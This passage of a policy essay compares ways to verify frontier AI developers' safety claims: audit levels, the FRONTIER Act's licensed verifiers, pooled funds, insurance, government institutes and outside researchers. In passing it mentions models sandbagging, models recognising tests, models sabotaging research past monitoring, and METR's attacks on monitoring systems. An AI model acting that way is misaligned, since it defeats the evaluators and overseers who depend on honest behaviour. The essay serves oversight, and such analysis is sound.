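| 3: high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed large training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
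| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. By these descriptions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closest to level 1 and METR's work inside Anthropic to level 2. A published level would have helped DigiNotar's customers, who could not tell how deeply the auditors had looked.

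The independence rules get stricter at each level. At level 1, the auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, it also needs several sources of income and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. The paper therefore lets developers pay for audits that could catch carelessness, but not for audits meant to catch concealment.

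AI auditors can find it hard to avoid relying too much on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold, though auditors could also take on smaller developers or other work.

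They also recognised that fixed fees were not enough, because an auditor might fear losing future work or access if it displeased a developer. They called for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, but did not choose one because so few had been tested. Anthropic is still paying Accenture directly.

In the meantime, common contract terms could reduce how much developers shop around for lenient evaluators. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators are required to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. If every respected evaluator insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer could not get an easier contract from another of them. But the standard cannot make developers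 hire forum members or keep those whose findings they dislike.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, wants developers to keep more control. Its 2025 report on outside assessment recommends such assessment "where appropriate", with timing and depth that suit the model and the risk. Assessors would receive only the minimum information necessary. The report also allows a company's own staff to do some open-ended assessments, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original testing. Brundage and colleagues do not count such staff as independent. The Forum has good reasons for caution, since a leaked model could do great harm and few outsiders have the necessary skills and security. But a verifier that receives only the minimum information depends on the developer to judge what is necessary.

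The report usefully separates confirmation, where an assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessment, where the assessor uses different methods. These correspond to the two ways Goldman's second expert can add something to the first. The report suggests that confirming a few points may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold. However, outsiders often doubt that a model is far from the threshold, and an error in the developer's tests could make a dangerous model look safe enough to escape robustness assessment.

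Supporters of hired auditors can answer that readers need not accept a developer's refusal to give access at face value. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may, when a developer denies them access without good reason. This would penalise the developer for secrecy, provided the auditor could afford to lose the client.

### Licensed private verifiers

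An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify developers against outcomes the government has set. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a version called "private governance". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises their reasoning that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep improving their methods.

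Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that this approach separates the company that builds a system from the organisation that tests it and the authority that sets the standard. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation, so it is defending its own work. It wants independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test AI models directly instead of only checking whether a company has followed its own policy.

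American lawmakers have tried several versions:

| Law or bill | Who selects and pays the IVO | What a developer gets from certification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | The developer selects from licensed IVOs; the Commerce Department would write rules on funding | The largest developers must take part | Apparently not passed |
| SB 813 (California) | Typically the developer | Protection from lawsuits over harm | Failed this session |
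| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five IVOs approved by the state | Help in court, without complete protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |

Virginia has ordered a study of the model but has not adopted it.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But if the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

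The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its IVO rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The process would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department licenses an IVO after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.
2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Each day of refusal could bring a fine of up to $1 million.
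3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the department at the same time. The report covers models that the developer uses only internally, and describes any limits on what the IVO could see.
4. The developer replies within 14 days with the corrections it plans, and the IVO says whether they are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version. Officials can ask the department to review redactions they think too broad.
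6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model.

This would give verifiers much stronger rights to evidence and publication than METR and Transluce have under their current contracts.

The bill is weakest on how verifiers are chosen and paid. Its IVO section does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of a less demanding yearly audit, which also applies to smaller developers. The IVO section has no such ban, though the Commerce Department could add one. AI Frontiers argues that any system in which developers select and pay their certifiers rewards low standards. In the credit rating market, new competitors tended to give higher grades than the established agencies, so competition may lower standards.

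Supporters of the bill, including Fathom, reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable in practice. Like the threat of a damaged reputation, the threat of losing a licence would work best for failures that come to light quickly, and an underestimated risk of catastrophe may not come to light quickly. A lenient verifier would also have little reason to fear lawsuits, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all suits over catastrophes. That protection may be necessary to persuade small nonprofits to take part, but it removes another penalty for poor work.

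The department's power to order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings would be a better tool. These assessments could act as back-checks if a different IVO did them on a random sample of cases, which the bill allows but does not require.

Another difficulty is that the government would be reluctant to revoke a verifier's licence if only one or two organisations had one. A bigger market would solve that problem but make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient verifier. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than the mandatory certification it favours for catastrophic risks. If few independent verification organisations (IVOs) qualify, the government could assign them to developers, which would prevent shopping.

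The standard is also hard to apply. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Testing can inform that judgement, but deciding how much risk of mass death to accept for a new medicine or a faster computer program takes more than technical skill. Two honest IVOs could agree on all the evidence and still reach different verdicts, which would let a developer choose whichever IVO was more favourable.

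Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events, oversight begins too late. The bill's timetable is also slow. If it had become law at the start of December 2026, the licensing rules would have been due around the end of May 2027. Developers would then have had a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO, and some might not have done so until well into 2028.

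### Pooled funds and philanthropy

A common fund could remove the link between a developer and its verifier without a licensing system. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a nonprofit-run fund. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and would rotate any assessor that had worked with a single company for a set period. They calculate that a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Level 2 audits cost about $1 million each, so $10 million would pay for about ten.

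The closest tested precedent is the experiment in Gujarat, where a central pool paid auditors a fixed fee. But the researchers there assigned auditors at random, whereas Koivula and Tlaie's fund would choose among qualified assessors. The assessors would then need to please the fund, which would depend on the industry. The fund would have little reason to favour one developer over another, but it might avoid assessors whose findings could alarm the public about AI in general. Assigning qualified assessors at random would reduce this risk.

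The companies could also stop contributing, unless a law made them pay. Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy framework supports pooled funding, along with safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Pooled funding doesn't stop a developer from deciding what evidence the fund's assessors may see. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have sufficient access and a protected channel for reporting interference, but the fund would need an agreement or a law to secure either.

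Donations already allow some evaluators, including METR, to work without taking fees from developers. But donors decide which organisations and questions to support, and some may own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie also think donations are too small and unpredictable to support evaluation at the scale needed. Donors are better suited to paying for new methods and evaluation groups than for routine checks on some of the world's richest companies.

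### Insurers

Insurance would give verifiers a reason to assess risks accurately, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage. An AI Frontiers essay therefore proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and charge a higher premium for weaker safeguards. The Institute for Law and AI, which republished the essay, argues that insurers act as private regulators out of self-interest. Lower risks let them win customers with cheaper policies, and preventing accidents after they sell a policy saves them money.

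*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, uses the example of Philadelphia, where wooden houses often burned down. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurance company there that encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Trout and Dattani work for a company that insures AI, so they would gain if governments took their advice.

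Fires were common enough for an insurer to learn which houses burned, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. If six developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about one every 17 years. At 0.1%, there would be about one every 167 years. An insurer would have to set a premium before its claims records could show which figure was right. Insurers do cover rare earthquakes, but they can draw on geological records and studies of how buildings fail.

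An insurer also cares only about losses up to the limit of its policy. Suppose an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. Its average cost to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer that would pay out at most $5 billion faces an average cost of $5 million a year. If a thorough audit would halve the risk, it would be worth $500 million a year to society and $2.5 million to the insurer. A level 3 audit, at several million dollars a year, could cost the insurer more than it saved.

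Developers could also shop for a favorable risk assessment by asking several insurers for quotes and taking the cheapest. That quote will often come from the insurer that most underestimates the danger. Unlike a lenient rating agency, the insurer has its own money at stake, but it may collect premiums for many years before it learns of its mistake.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are cautious because they cannot see which models their customers use, or whether the safety controls their customers describe exist. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never produced a good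 way to verify such controls. Insurers may therefore need independent verifiers before they can replace them.

For the largest losses, Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that would cover AI disasters and charge developers compulsory fees based on the risk they pose. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. To set the fees, the government would need the same evidence about risk as a private insurer.

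AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money in a separate fund, and an AI developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Because they had money at stake, the interest they demanded would give the public an estimate of the risk. But investors would know no more about a developer's internal systems than other outsiders, just as buyers of mortgage bonds knew little about the loans behind them.

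Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each AI company pay part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes, which would give rivals a reason to monitor each other and might lead them to form a mutual insurer. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations began in a similar way. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Rival AI developers have the expertise to inspect one another. But they also have an interest in learning one another's secrets, and a shared interest in avoiding news that could bring stricter laws.

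Insurance is more promising for common, limited harms, such as leaked data or costly wrong answers, because insurers would soon learn from the claims they receive which safeguards work. Premiums for catastrophes would mostly reflect guesses, and people could mistake a low premium for proof of safety.

### Governments

A government evaluator does not need fees from developers, and a law can give it access that no private verifier could negotiate. The evaluator can also use classified knowledge about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outside testing may be especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

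The UK AI Security Institute has spent three years evaluating AI models. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Brundage and colleagues put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and say it publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments do. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has begun testing models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers cannot train their models on these test questions because they have never seen them, though a model might still detect that it is being tested.

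The European Union leaves more of the work to private assessors. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to arrange independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The code is weak on selection because the developer looks for its own assessor, and the shortage of assessors could give a reluctant company an excuse to go without one.

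Governments have their own interests. They buy AI systems, compete with other countries to build them, and may quarrel with the companies that sell them. Two disputes in 2026 show why these interests matter.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. No private evaluator could have stopped a release in this way. But trust in the government's use of this power depends on the evidence behind it, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the government applies the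 same standard to every company.

The other dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

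The Pentagon, not the government's technical evaluators, made the designation, so it does not show that the evaluators' work is biased. But any CAISI report on Claude during the dispute would have come from a government fighting Anthropic in court. Readers would have had reason to discount its criticism and give its praise extra weight. The opposite would apply to a company whose models the government relied on and wanted to keep using.

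The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so an IVO would not have to assess whether a model was too dangerous for some official uses. The bill would also let the commerce secretary appoint the official who licenses IVOs. A secretary who disliked a company, or wanted its products, would then have power over the official who decides which verifiers are available to it.

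Supporters of government testing can reply that other countries' institutes have different interests. A British institute reporting on an American model would at least not belong to the same government as the Pentagon. But Britain also wants good relations with American companies, and institutes that use the same methods may make the same mistakes. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers common guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including Britain, Japan, the EU and the United States.

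Publication is probably a better safeguard. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, while withholding details that would help somebody build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Researchers elsewhere could then repeat some of the tests and check whether politics had affected the results.

### Researchers who need no invitation

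Anyone with an account can test a public model, so the developer cannot choose the testers or set their questions. Testers also see what an ordinary user or attacker would see, which is useful for testing safeguards. A company may relax its limits for an official evaluator, but Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would undermine a test of whether the company notices suspicious accounts.

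Researchers who look for ways around a model's safeguards often break the company's terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Participants at a workshop described by Stanford HAI and Princeton CITP called for legal safe harbours to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Software security researchers already have some protection of this kind. Brundage and colleagues support narrow safe harbours for people who follow accepted good practice, but want lawmakers to avoid excusing harmful conduct.

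A safe harbour would protect researchers from punishment but would not show them what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's early tests of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its results were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without the testers noticing. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company uses only internally. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outsiders can examine its internals. They still cannot see the training records or how the developer uses the model.

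These researchers have their own incentives too. A striking failure brings attention, while a month of finding nothing may not lead to a publication. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of safety, but a failure that other people can reproduce is excellent evidence of a problem, whatever the finder hoped to gain. That is enough to justify legal protection for them, since it imposes little burden and doesn't interfere with other kinds of verification.

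### Matching the claim to the verifier

No single verifier can check everything a developer says about safety. The table lists suggested combinations of verifiers for three kinds of claim, and shows which are based on evidence from the AI field and which are inferred from other fields.

| Claim | Example | Suggested verifiers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Two evaluation teams with different methods, a government institute for classified questions, and protected outside researchers | AI evidence on shared errors and on models that recognise tests; inference from pollution audits for back-checks |
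| Internal safeguards | Monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage research | An embedded evaluator, plus a separate team that attacks the safeguards | AI evidence from METR's attacks on monitoring systems; inference from DigiNotar for published scope |
| Company conduct | The company followed its release policy and disclosed every serious incident | A licensed auditor with a legal right to records, and a protected channel for staff | Almost entirely inference from financial and security audits |

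In all three cases, someone other than the developer should choose the verifier from a list of qualified organisations. The developer could object to a choice because of security or a conflict of interest, but not because the verifier was strict. A fund or a government body could assign the verifier, preferably at random. This is an inference from Gujarat, where random assignment was part of a larger package and other people could repeat the measurements. Nobody appears to have tried it with AI developers.

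Claims about model behaviour are the easiest to recheck. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings. It should also use some methods of its own, since repeating a flawed test would only repeat the flaw. For ordinary public models, this may require little more than an account and enough computing time. But checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test will require records of real use.

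Internal safeguards are harder to verify because the evaluator needs access to the safeguards themselves. An evaluator embedded in the company can learn where the gaps are likely to be, but the longer it stays, the more it may come to accept the company's explanations. A separate team that had no part in the embedded evaluator's advice should therefore carry out the test attacks. Both teams should publish which parts of the system they tested and what the developer withheld. METR's successful attacks show that outsiders can find weaknesses in such systems. Researchers could directly test whether two teams would find more weaknesses than one team given twice the time, which METR's attacks do not establish.

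Verifying claims about a company's conduct depends most on legal power. A laboratory can repeat a test of a model, but it cannot recreate a meeting in which managers decided to ignore the result. The auditor needs records that the company cannot secretly alter, and employees must be free to talk to the auditor without permission. The dismissals at OpenAI make that freedom more important. A government may have to compel access, but the auditor should also report to the public, so that officials cannot hide findings about a supplier they depend on or use them selectively against a company they dislike.

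Developers often combine all three kinds of claim in one sentence. When Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", it relies on claims about how its models behave, whether its monitoring would catch misbehavior, and whether its staff followed company procedures. Verifiers should report on each part separately. METR's October review did some of this, but a hospital or legislator who read only that METR agreed with the rating might think it had also endorsed Anthropic's safeguards.
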